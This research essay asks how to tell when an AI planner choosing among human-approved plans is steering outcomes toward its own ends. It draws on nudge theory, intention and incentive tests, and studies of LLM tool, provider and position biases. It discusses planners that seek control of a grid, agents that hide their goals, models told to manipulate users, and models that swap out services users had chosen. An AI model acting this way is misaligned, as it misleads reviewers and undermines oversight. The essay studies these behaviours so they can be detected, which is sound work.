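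Knowing the consequences some of the time may be enough. An overseer could pick a few approved plans at random and investigate at length what an informed reviewer would have chosen in each case. If the planner departs from that choice 30% of the time, ten such studies have a 97% chance of finding at least one departure. This works only for consequences that a long investigation can uncover, and the overseer has to keep the planner from knowing which choices they will study.

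Even a perfect study of this kind can't separate steering from error. An informed reviewer always picks the best plan, while an honest planner with limited foresight sometimes picks a worse one. If the informed choice is the reference, that worse plan has a probability of zero, so picking it looks like infinitely strong selection. We could measure the loss in informed value instead. That is a reasonable measure of harm, but an honest mistake may lose more value than a successful attempt at steering. The informed choice therefore shows what a perfect planner would choose, and an unsteered planner may do much worse.

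Some people would go further and use what the reviewer would choose after also thinking through their own values. A reviewer who cares about cheap electricity and local independence may not know how to trade one against the other until they have considered some cases. But the result may depend on which cases they consider and in what order, and members of a review committee may end up disagreeing more than they did at first. Reflection could also change which plans a reviewer approves, so the baseline would no longer be a choice among the same plans. If the planner supplies the cases or the arguments, it gains another way to influence the outcome.

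A planner with its own ends could also pick the same plan that an informed and reflective reviewer would have picked, because it happened to suit them both. The planner would score zero, and the reviewer would have no reason to object to the plan. But on the next task, the two might want different things.

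## Defining steering by what the planner's choice depends on

A planner and an informed reviewer can choose the same plan for different reasons, and comparing plans or outcomes won't reveal the difference. The main alternative is to define steering by the planner's reasons. On this view, a planner steers when it picks a plan because of some consequence it wants for its own ends, no matter how likely that consequence already was.

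Economists and philosophers have had a similar disagreement about nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to pick one, without forbidding the others or making them much more costly.

### The nudge dispute

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. The director could choose the order best for the customers, choose at random, or maliciously try to make everyone obese. The food has to go in some order, and Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the random or the malicious one.

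Thaler and Sunstein's main real example is retirement saving. When employers enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out, initial enrollment rose from 49% to 86%. An employer needs some rule for people who do nothing, and either rule changes what people end up with, so Thaler and Sunstein think neither is more objectionable as meddling. Requiring everyone to state a choice doesn't avoid the problem, because enrollment then falls between the other two results. They also consider giving people whatever most of them would choose, but note that this choice may itself depend on the default. As a baseline, the reviewer's own pick had the same weakness when the planner wrote the list.

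The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that unavoidable influence differs from influence that somebody intends. They argue that a nudge meant to weaken someone's control over their own thinking is, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They also find something paternalistic in designing policies to exploit people's psychological foibles, even for their own benefit (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Their objection might therefore apply to only one of two cafeterias that have the same layout and sell the same number of apples.

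Thaler and Sunstein's own definition supports the distinction. They call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices for their own good. A random order of food isn't paternalistic by this definition, though it still affects what people eat. Their argument therefore shows that influence is unavoidable, but not that paternalism is. They may still be right that a well-meant order is better than a random one.

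Every way of picking among approved plans favors some outcomes, so a complaint about steering has to be about the planner's purpose. We can investigate that purpose by testing what would change the planner's choice, since we can't simply trust the planner's own report of it.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

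Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a strip of three icy squares. It tries to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse tries to go right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it switches. It also switches if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. These changes show that the mouse moves as it does to get the cheese.

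Another experiment tests whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

We could test the grid planner in a similar way. Suppose it has proposed a single-supplier plan, and we suspect it chose the plan to increase that supplier's profit. We run it again on a version of the task in which a different firm owns the factory, with the same costs and reliability. If the planner drops the plan, its choice may have depended partly on the first firm's profit. If it keeps the plan regardless of who owns the factory, but drops it when maintenance becomes expensive, the choice more likely depended on maintenance costs. The main advantage of this approach is that neither result requires an estimate of how often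 an unsteered planner would choose a single supplier.

However, the proof that Kenton and colleagues' method works assumes that an agent with several equally good options always picks the first in some fixed order, so it never switches without a reason. Real planners may not do this. A planner that broke ties by the alphabetical order of the firms' names might also switch plans when the factory changed hands, even though it didn't care who profited.

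The result also depends on what we count as the system. A thermostat won't reverse its behavior if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly, because the trained policy is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one. If reviewers approved single-supplier plans more readily during training, the planner may have learned a habit of choosing them that it keeps even when they stop being useful. A planner with that habit fails the test of adaptation on its own but passes it when counted together with its training process.

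### Intended outcomes and side effects

Language models can adapt to facts described in a prompt, so researchers can also test them without retraining. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues did this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), using a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent.

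In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

For the grid, we can imagine the region will depend on one supplier whichever plan goes ahead. Dependence was the planner's aim if it then no longer prefers the plan it submitted, and a side effect if it still prefers that plan because maintenance is cheap. Sometimes it takes several outcomes together to explain the choice, so the full definition uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if they were the same under both plans, would make the alternative just as good.

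The definition also needs a reference set of other policies the agent could have followed, and the choice of set can change the answer. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns one point if a user keeps watching. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system knows which. It can keep the user watching by showing either what they prefer or addictive content.

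Suppose the system shows addictive content. Under the definition, it does so in order to keep the user watching if the alternative is always showing comedy, which works only half the time. But if the only alternative in the reference set is showing what the user prefers, the system doesn't intend any outcome, because that alternative is already just as good for it without any outcome being guaranteed. Yet this is the choice users would care about. The same problem arises when a planner chooses between two approved plans that serve its ends equally well. The definition can explain why the planner rejected worse plans, but not why it picked one of these two.

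Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by telling it that an outcome had already happened and seeing whether its answer changed. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. Getting help to the user was apparently a reason for the first answer.

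Another test gave a false result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to the danger or changed how it understood the request. Newer models could produce the same kind of error. For example, telling a planner that the region will depend on one supplier anyway may also reveal that somebody is worried about suppliers.

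### Influence that nobody intended

Designers can look for bad incentives before they run a system. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a graph whose arrows show how an agent's decision affects other things and how these affect its goal. They use the graph to work out what the agent could have an incentive to control. The agent has no incentive to control something that its decision can't affect or that doesn't affect its goal.

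Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove unwanted incentives by training the agent as if some of its actions' effects didn't exist. In their simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns one point and the short way earns ten, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person would stay put whatever the agent did. Pushing then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

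The method removes the agent's reason to influence something, but the agent may still influence it. One simulation used a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed but didn't stop the drift in those tastes, without much loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations tended to cause more, because they showed people the same topics more often.

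A planner with no interest in suppliers could similarly choose single-supplier plans for one region after another because they were cheap. If all plans were weighted equally, each choice would score 5.6 bits of selection for dependence. The tests of reasons would show that the planner wasn't aiming at dependence, but the regions would be just as dependent as if it had been.

The planner's reasons would matter more if conditions changed. If the reviewer banned single-supplier plans, a planner that only wanted to save money would probably choose the next cheapest design. A planner that wanted one firm to win would have a reason to find five suppliers that the firm secretly owned. Knowing the reasons helps the reviewer predict what the planner will do next, but not measure the harm so far.

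Farquhar and colleagues' method also needs a baseline. To calculate the reward as if the agent couldn't change people's tastes, we have to decide what those tastes would be instead. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how tastes normally change, or freezing tastes at their starting point. The three baselines gave similar results in the recommender simulation, where the default policy chose articles at random, but they may not in other settings.

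### Intent in research on manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat incentive, intent, covertness and harm as separate parts of manipulation. A system may have an incentive to influence people but never learn to act on it. There is also a tiny probability that an untrained system with no such incentive would happen to do exactly what a manipulator would. They say a system intends to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This definition doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind.

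They contrast incidental influence, such as random chance, with a deliberate, systematic pattern that serves some later outcome. "Deliberate" and "systematic" shouldn't be treated as the same thing because, as the recommender simulation shows, an accurate recommender can change people's tastes in a regular way without aiming to.

Carroll and colleagues note that some definitions of intent are hard to apply because a language model's objectives and beliefs about the world are not directly visible. They suggest that tools for examining the inside of a model might help. But finding a representation of a supplier's profits inside the grid planner wouldn't settle whether it was steering, because the planner might need that representation to predict prices. We would have to show that its choice of plan depended on a goal of raising those profits.

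*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, measures manipulation as both a process and an outcome. It defines manipulation as influencing people by circumventing their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read information cards. In one condition, the model was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative techniques, while in another it was given the hidden goal but told not to deceive.

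How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior. This is good evidence that process and outcome need separate measurements. The control group's cards also favored one side, so the comparison measures the effect of talking to the model rather than reading slanted cards. Balanced cards would have given a different baseline and perhaps a larger effect.

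A definition based on how the model treats people's reasoning would miss many planners that steer. A planner could describe every consequence of its plan honestly, leave the reviewer to think it over, and still have picked that plan from 1,000 acceptable ones because it served the planner's own goals.

### Changing the planner's goal

We could also imagine changing the planner's goal and see whether its plan changes. Mutual information measures this dependence as the average number of bits that learning the goal provides about the plan. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, use it to train agents in simple games to reveal or hide their goals. For one choice of plan, the formula is

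mutual information = sum over goals g and plans a of P(g) × P(a given g) × log₂ (P(a given g) / P(a))

Here P(g) is the probability of a goal, and P(a) is the probability of a plan averaged over all goals. Strouse and colleagues call this average the base policy and compare it to the agent's habit when it doesn't know its goal.

Suppose the grid planner's goal is equally likely to be profit for supplier A or profit for supplier B, and it always picks the plan that favors that supplier. Given the goal, the plan it picks has probability 1. Averaged over the two goals, each plan has probability 1/2. The mutual information between goal and plan is therefore log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit.

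Now suppose the planner wants either supplier A to profit or cheap power for a new factory, again with equal probability. Either goal would be easier to achieve if the planner's own software ran the grid, so the planner always picks the same plan, one that gives it control. Because the plan has probability one under either goal, the mutual information between goal and plan is 0 bits, even though the planner chose the plan on purpose. If the plan stopped giving it control, the planner would have reason to pick a different one under either goal, so changing the plan's consequences reveals a purpose that changing the goal does not.

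This second case matters because of instrumental convergence, the idea that many goals may share purposes such as gaining resources. These purposes are among those that worry people most about advanced AI, and a test that only compares goals could miss them completely.

If the mutual information between the goal and the plan is zero, nobody can guess the goal from the plan any better than chance. In two simple games, Strouse and colleagues found that agents trained to hide their goals left a competing agent with less reward. A planner could similarly hide its goal by favoring plans that would serve many goals.

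Adding a planner that cares only about the task can make the shared plan informative again. Suppose this task-only planner never picks the plan that gives the planner control, while the other two always do. The scores then depend on how likely we think the planner is to be task-only.

| Probability of a task-only planner | Average probability of the control plan | Bits of selection if the planner picks it | Mutual information in bits |
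|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| One in three | 67% | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |

The base policy is a reference distribution whose probabilities depend on the goals and weights we choose. The second and last rows have the same mutual information because mutual information is an average over all the planners, including those that only do the task. We can therefore learn little from it about how unusual one planner's choice was.

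Mutual information can also be positive when the goal doesn't cause the plan. If supplier A trained the planner on its own designs and also gave it a goal of helping supplier A, the planner might pick A's designs only because it was trained on them. To test whether the goal caused the choice, we would have to change only the goal. Retraining might not achieve this, since it could change the planner's other tendencies too.

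### ARC's comparison of possible futures

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest comparing the options an AI considered and the people who would result from each. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly about getting AI systems to report what they know, but an appendix deals with manipulation too subtle for people to notice, even if the AI honestly answers the simpler questions they could ask it. The appendix starts from the idea that such manipulation is rare unless somebody selects their actions very carefully.

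Their example is a marketer who wants the world to make as many paperclips as possible and carefully chooses a ten-second ad. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. The viewer is happy with the result and may see nothing wrong with how they reached it. But before watching the ad, they had no strong preference among the many ads they might have watched. Almost all the versions of them who watched other ads would think the paperclip outcome was bad. Comparing these versions shows that something is odd, even if nobody knows how the ad works.

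A grid plan could also change the people who later judge it. Suppose residents would come to like depending on one supplier under the chosen plan but dislike it under the other 999. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the plan was good. Comparing options can also catch the planner that wanted control for two different goals, because most of the plans it considered would not have given it control.

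A commenter asked what would happen if most AIs merged their goals, so that most of the possible ads pushed people the same way. Christiano replied that even two AIs could cause this problem. If each tries to manipulate you and one succeeds whenever the other fails, changing one AI's decision makes no difference to you. He hoped to vary all the AIs' decisions at once, which didn't seem much harder to him than varying one, though that was already difficult. He also clarified that he was comparing ads an AI had considered, not values it might have had.

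Ward and colleagues' definition has a similar weakness. If two planners can each make a region depend on the same supplier, and each is certain that the other will, then under the definition neither intends the dependence, because it would happen whatever either planner did alone.

The commenter also asked why the test wouldn't filter out a friend's good arguments along with an enemy's bad ones. Christiano agreed that it would filter out anything that significantly changed your values unless you specifically wanted that influence. You can choose which arguments to hear, but if you can't tell whether your friend is helping or manipulating you, the test won't help you find out. This also seriously limits the test's use for judging plans, since an unusually good plan may change people's minds in a way that few other plans would.

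ARC's report gives another example of rarity misleading us. Ordinary air might be one of the few possible mixtures of gases in which people stay sane for long, so if we averaged over all the mixtures, going mad would look normal. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average result as the default but let other evidence overrule it, such as evidence that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They don't use what would have happened without the AI's involvement as the default, because somebody else might already be manipulating people in that case.

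The average still depends on which options we include and how we weight them. As with the padded list of ferry timetables, if the marketer considered 980 ads that would make people love paperclips and 20 that wouldn't, loving paperclips would be the usual result. Christiano and colleagues would also include the actions that other AIs or attackers might have taken, but they aren't sure an AI could answer questions about so many hypothetical choices.

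### The same planner without its own ends

The complaint about the grid planner was that it served its own ends, so the most relevant comparison is probably the same planner without those ends but with the same knowledge, skills and instructions. This comparison avoids some of the problems with counting plans. Listing the same bridge in ten colors doesn't matter unless it changes what the planner would choose, and cheap maintenance can be an innocent reason for choosing a single supplier.

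We would still have to decide which goals are the planner's own. A desire to cut costs may come from the reviewer's instructions, while a preference for symmetrical networks may be left over from training and serve neither the reviewer nor any larger goal of the planner's.

Even if we could remove exactly the right ends, the planner would still have to choose. In the earlier case, 60 plans tied for first place, and 12 of them used a single supplier. How often the planner would pick one of those 12 depends on its tie-break, which would have to work without any ends of its own.

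## Whether a choice between acceptable plans can be arbitrary

Even a planner with no goals of its own would have to choose one of the 60 grid plans that tied for first place, and the natural suggestion is that it should choose arbitrarily. People call a choice arbitrary in at least three senses: nobody had a reason for it, whoever made it ignored its consequences, or it shows no tendency when repeated. A choice can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not the others.

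Suppose a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans always takes the can on the right-hand end without thinking. The shopper has no reason to prefer that can and isn't thinking about the consequences, but anyone who watched for a month would see a strong tendency. An official who breaks ties between bidders alphabetically also ignores the consequences but has a reason, the rule, and firms early in the alphabet keep winning. A manager who spreads contracts evenly among five equally good firms has a reason for every award and looks closely at who gets the money, but favors no firm over the years.

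A choice that depends on consequences but has no reason behind it is harder to find, because anyone who picks a plan for its consequences has a reason. The closest case is probably a habit left over from training, such as proposing single-supplier plans because reviewers used to approve them more readily. The results of earlier choices explain the habit, but the planner has no reason for its current choice.

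| Choice | Made for no reason | Made without regard to consequences | Shows no tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the right-hand can | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breaking ties alphabetically | No | Yes | No |
| Evening out contracts among firms | No | No | Yes |
| Repeating a habit that training rewarded | Yes | Only in the present | No |

The complaint that a planner steers is mainly about consequences. The official isn't steering contracts to Aardvark Electric, since the firm would stop winning if it changed its name to Zebra Electric. But with five bidders and equal weights, each award to Aardvark still scores 2.3 bits of selection, because the measure counts any tendency, whatever produced it.

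### Picking and choosing

The usual starting point in philosophy is "Picking and Choosing" by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser (*Social Research*, 1977). On their account, we choose when we select an option because we have a reason to prefer it. We pick when we are indifferent between the options, can't have them all, and would rather have any one of them than none. In a later piece, Ullmann-Margalit used a row of Campbell's soup cans as an example and argued that picking is pervasive, and that life in commercial societies would be much harder if people tried to choose instead. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the 1977 paper with shaping an entire career, including the work on cafeterias and nudges.

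Some earlier philosophers had doubted that picking was possible. In the puzzle named after the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands midway between two identical piles of hay, has no reason to go to one rather than the other, and starves. Aristotle had described a similar case, of a man equally hungry and thirsty. The donkey has to starve only if every selection needs a reason that favors the selected option over its rivals. But the donkey has a good reason to eat one of the piles, and doesn't need a further reason to eat the left one. Similarly, a reviewer can have a good reason to build some grid but no reason to build plan 417 instead of plan 418.

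When a donkey goes left without a reason, something still causes it to, perhaps a stronger right leg. Picking can therefore be regular to any degree, and knowing that someone had no reason for a choice doesn't let us predict how often they would repeat it.

Nicholas Rescher, who wrote a history of the puzzle around 1960, argued that a rational person must choose at random when the reasons for the options are exactly balanced, because any other method would treat one option as if something favored it. This is convincing when other people have a stake in the result, as bidders for a contract do, but less convincing when someone is picking a can of soup. A shopper who always takes the right-hand can treats no one unfairly, and it would be odd to call them irrational for not tossing a coin.

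In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's account, whether a selection is a picking or a choosing depends on the selector's preferences. The reviewer is indifferent between the 60 tied plans and would have to pick. A planner that wants one supplier to profit is not indifferent, so it chooses from the same list. The reviewer's approval shows that the reviewer is indifferent, but not whether the planner is.

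People also pick when they know the options differ but don't think it worth finding out how. If studying the 60 plans properly would cost $5 million and the best is probably only $1 million better than a typical one, the reviewer is right to take any of them. But a planner that has already worked out the differences can use them to choose a plan, and the reviewer has sensibly decided not to look for them.

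### Plans that are unranked without being equal

Approved plans are rarely equally good, so a reviewer who can't rank them may not be indifferent between them. Suppose two plans for the grid each cost about $2 billion. One is more reliable and runs overhead lines across a range of hills. The other buries the lines and leaves the hills alone, but will take longer to repair when something fails. A reviewer might study both and conclude that neither is better. Suppose the overhead plan then becomes $1 million cheaper. If the two had been equally good, the overhead plan would now be better. Most reviewers would be just as torn as before, so the plans weren't equally good.

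Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ruth Chang concludes from such cases that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Options on a par are comparable, but slightly improving one doesn't make it better than the other. Others say that such options are incomparable, or that it is vague which is better, or that one is better and we don't know which.

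Chang argues against incomparability through a chain of small steps. Mozart is clearly a more creative artist than a terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Making the sculptor slightly better surely can't make them incomparable. Enough such steps lead to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, although neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Critics reply that the same kind of reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. The dispute remains open, but none of the rival views makes the two grid plans equally good.

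A reviewer who approves a plan has checked that it is good enough on criteria such as cost, reliability and disruption. Two approved plans will usually each be better in some respects and worse in others, and they would be equal overall only if those differences cancelled out exactly.

This weakens the case for treating them alike. Red and green bridges get equal weight because swapping them changes nothing that matters, but swapping overhead lines for buried ones changes a great deal. A series of such swaps can also leave the region worse off. Suppose the planner proposes the overhead plan at the reduced price, replaces it with the buried plan, and then replaces that with the overhead plan at the original price. The reviewer ranks neither replacement below the plan it replaced, so has no grounds for objecting to either. Yet the region ends up paying $1 million more for the grid it was first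 offered. This couldn't happen if the plans were equally good, because two plans that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other. A reviewer can prevent it by comparing each revision with every earlier version, not just the previous one.

Chang also suggests that people choosing between two careers that are on a par can commit to one and thereby give themselves a new reason to pursue it. A choice made this way isn't arbitrary in the sense of lacking a reason. But if the planner makes the commitment, it decides whether the region cares more about its hills or its repair times, and acquires an end of its own by doing so. If anyone is to make that commitment, it should be the people who will live with it, so the reviewer has to see at least the main ways the approved plans differ.

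### How people pick

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known experiment on picking. Researchers in a store asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. Of the 52 shoppers, 12% named the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. If position made no difference, a spread at least this uneven would come up about once in 70 such experiments.

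When the researchers asked for reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. They plainly hadn't set out to favor the right-hand pair. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have carried over the habit of shopping around, holding off on the pairs they looked at first. If so, shoppers tended to choose whichever pair they looked at last, and the researchers couldn't distinguish that from a tendency to choose the one on the right with this layout.

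One experiment with 52 people doesn't establish how large such tendencies usually are. But the shoppers believed that the identical stockings differed, which makes the result more relevant to a reviewer. Someone who picks from a list of plans they can't really tell apart may sincerely call the pick a judgment of quality, and their explanation won't reveal that the order of the list decided it.

Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary and consequential decisions more directly in 2019. About 20 people saw pairs of charities and pressed one of two keys to choose between them, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In consequential trials, the chosen charity could receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In arbitrary trials, each could receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The researchers looked for the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity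 before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet had made it famous in the 1980s with experiments in which people flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. Some took his results as evidence that the brain decides before the person does.

The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary decisions but was largely absent before the consequential ones, whether the comparison between charities was easy or hard. Maoz and colleagues also built a computer model in which random fluctuations push an arbitrary decision over a threshold, while the values of the options drive a consequential one. So the two kinds of decision may be different processes in the brain, and results about one may not apply to the other.

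The sample was small and scalp recordings miss much brain activity, so the absence of this signal doesn't mean that nothing preceded the consequential decisions. Arbitrary decisions can also be biased even when random fluctuations contribute to them, because a noisy process can still favor one side, as the stocking shoppers did.

### The defaults of coding agents

Asking a language model for a random number is about the simplest test of how it picks. In 2024, engineers at the data company Gramener asked for numbers up to 100 and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored 47, Claude 3 Haiku favored 42 and Gemini favored 72. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may have different favorites or fewer of them. But learning to predict text doesn't guarantee an even spread, so telling a planner to pick a plan at random doesn't ensure that it will. The planner would have to call a random number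 generator, and somebody would have to check that it submitted the plan the generator indicated.

Recent coding agents have strong favorites of this kind. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave four agents from two providers six small decisions that the existing code left open, such as whether to identify records by integers. The agents shared a default for each decision and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the code instead, again in 359 of 360 runs.

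The test offered two options per decision, so a default this strong scores about one bit when compared with equal weights. Compared with another agent's choices, it scores roughly zero, because the agents all do the same thing. The agents dropped their defaults easily, which suggests that the defaults were only conventions. This doesn't quite prove it, since existing code is evidence of what the user wants, and an agent with a mild preference might still defer to the user.

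Models show tendencies in larger decisions too. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. On benchmark problems that didn't name a language, the models used Python 90 to 97% of the time. Users would often have wanted Python, so the researchers also described five projects for which they considered it a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs.

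Twist and colleagues then asked the same models to rank languages for those projects. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. As with the stocking shoppers, the models' account of what was best didn't explain what they picked. A model pursuing some goal through Python would have no obvious reason to recommend another language. The models more likely used Python because their training contained or rewarded a lot of it.

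More recent models seem a little more like they are making choices. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by Amplifying, reports on 810 responses from Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, to requests such as "add caching" that named no tool. In 13 of 20 categories, the most common answer changed with the type of project, as we would expect from a model that weighs circumstances. Fable often wrote its own code instead of adding a product, and gave reasons, for example that a project running as a single process didn't need a separate caching server. Amplifying sells similar benchmarks to tool vendors, so it has an interest in showing that models' default tools matter.

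Other answers hardly varied. Fable picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and deployment in all 55 cases and Stripe for payments in all 21. When asked which service to use for switching features on and off, it named PostHog all nine times, citing its free tier and bundled analytics. Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data runs to the same date, split its nine answers among three services. PostHog's free tier was available to both models, so Fable's stated reason can't fully explain the difference.

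The differences are wider across developers. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026), also from Amplifying, found that two coding agents had the same top pick in only 7 of 12 categories. One recommended a service called Statsig 27% of the time, while the other never did. Using one agent as the reference distribution for the other would make many ordinary differences between the products look like selection.

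### Models that favor particular providers

A tendency looks more suspicious when somebody profits from it. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write code for 30 kinds of task that call on an outside service, such as recognizing speech or hosting a website. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is zero when a model uses all providers equally and approaches one when it uses a single provider. The median index was 0.80. In the most extreme case, 98.6% of one model's answers for speech recognition used Google.

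The Gini index treats equal shares as neutral, but few people would expect a market to be divided equally, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon appeared a little over 30% of the time and Microsoft 2%. By this standard the models did not notably favor Amazon, but Microsoft's share of their code was less than a tenth of its market share. The prompts asked for "open-source services", which may have counted against some commercial products, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

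They also gave the models code that already used some service and asked for a routine change, such as fixing a bug. In 2% of more than 570,000 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's. This goes beyond picking, since the model overrode a choice the user had already made. Telling the model to keep the original service reduced the replacements but didn't eliminate them.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor the companies that made them, using 20 programming scenarios in which several companies offer comparable services. It compared ten models from companies such as Google, Amazon and OpenAI with a baseline of three models that have no known tie to any of the services. When the models only wrote code, six of the ten used their own company's services significantly more than the baseline did, by up to 18.8 percentage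 points. When they worked as agents and built a repository of ten files, the largest gap was 39.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gemini used Google's services in 79% of its agentic work, which implies that the unaffiliated models used them roughly 40% of the time. Its preference therefore amounts to about one bit relative to the unaffiliated models, or about two bits relative to equal shares for the five companies. Using the unaffiliated models as the baseline removes preferences that any model might have, such as one for services with good documentation. Catal and colleagues say that "unaffiliated" means only that they know of no relationship, and that they don't assume those models are neutral.

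Early picks also tended to carry over into later files. If the first file that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote used a Google service, so did about 90% of the later files for unrelated jobs, such as translating text. To see how much of this came from the first file, the researchers supplied one that used a provider they chose. Three models then mostly used the same provider in later files, but they did so 20 to 28 percentage points more often when it was their own company.

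A company's model may favor that company's services simply because it saw more examples of them in training, rather than out of self-dealing. There is direct evidence that exposure can be enough to increase such a bias. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of a single tool, and the model's bias toward that tool's provider grew, even though nobody had given it a goal of helping the provider. Catal and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as evidence of intent. Such evidence would require a test like the one for the grid planner, in which only the owner of the factory changed.

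### Position on a list

Blankenstein and colleagues mainly studied how models select among interchangeable tools, such as five services that can all report the weather. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. All seven models' choices were far from evenly split. Averaged over ten groups of tools, the total variation distance from equal shares ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 across models. The models also favored some positions on the list, with distances from 0.17 to 0.50.

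Position mattered most when no tool stood out. This matches the stocking result, except that here the researchers could separate the effect of position from that of the options themselves. The best predictor of which tool a model preferred was how closely the tool's description matched the request, and small changes to a description could shift the picks considerably. This suggests that wording was a cause, which a planner writing summaries for a reviewer could exploit. We would not expect this sensitivity to wording from a model trying to send business to one firm.

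Shopping agents behave similarly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each separately. All three models in the main experiment favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. For two of the models, placing a product in the top row increased its chance of being bought as much as halving its price.

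Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of product data. One update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. It is hard to think of a goal that a product's row would serve, let alone one that would reverse with a software update. A seller or platform that knows about the tendency could still use it for its own goals. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found large and predictable shifts in agents' purchases, and noted that the agents lack the mental limitations that usually explain such biases in people.

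An even result can also hide a tendency. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that if an agent always takes the first of two products, and each product comes first half the time, the two will sell equally well. Someone who looked only at sales would conclude that the agent was indifferent. The models in their experiments tended to choose whichever product came first.

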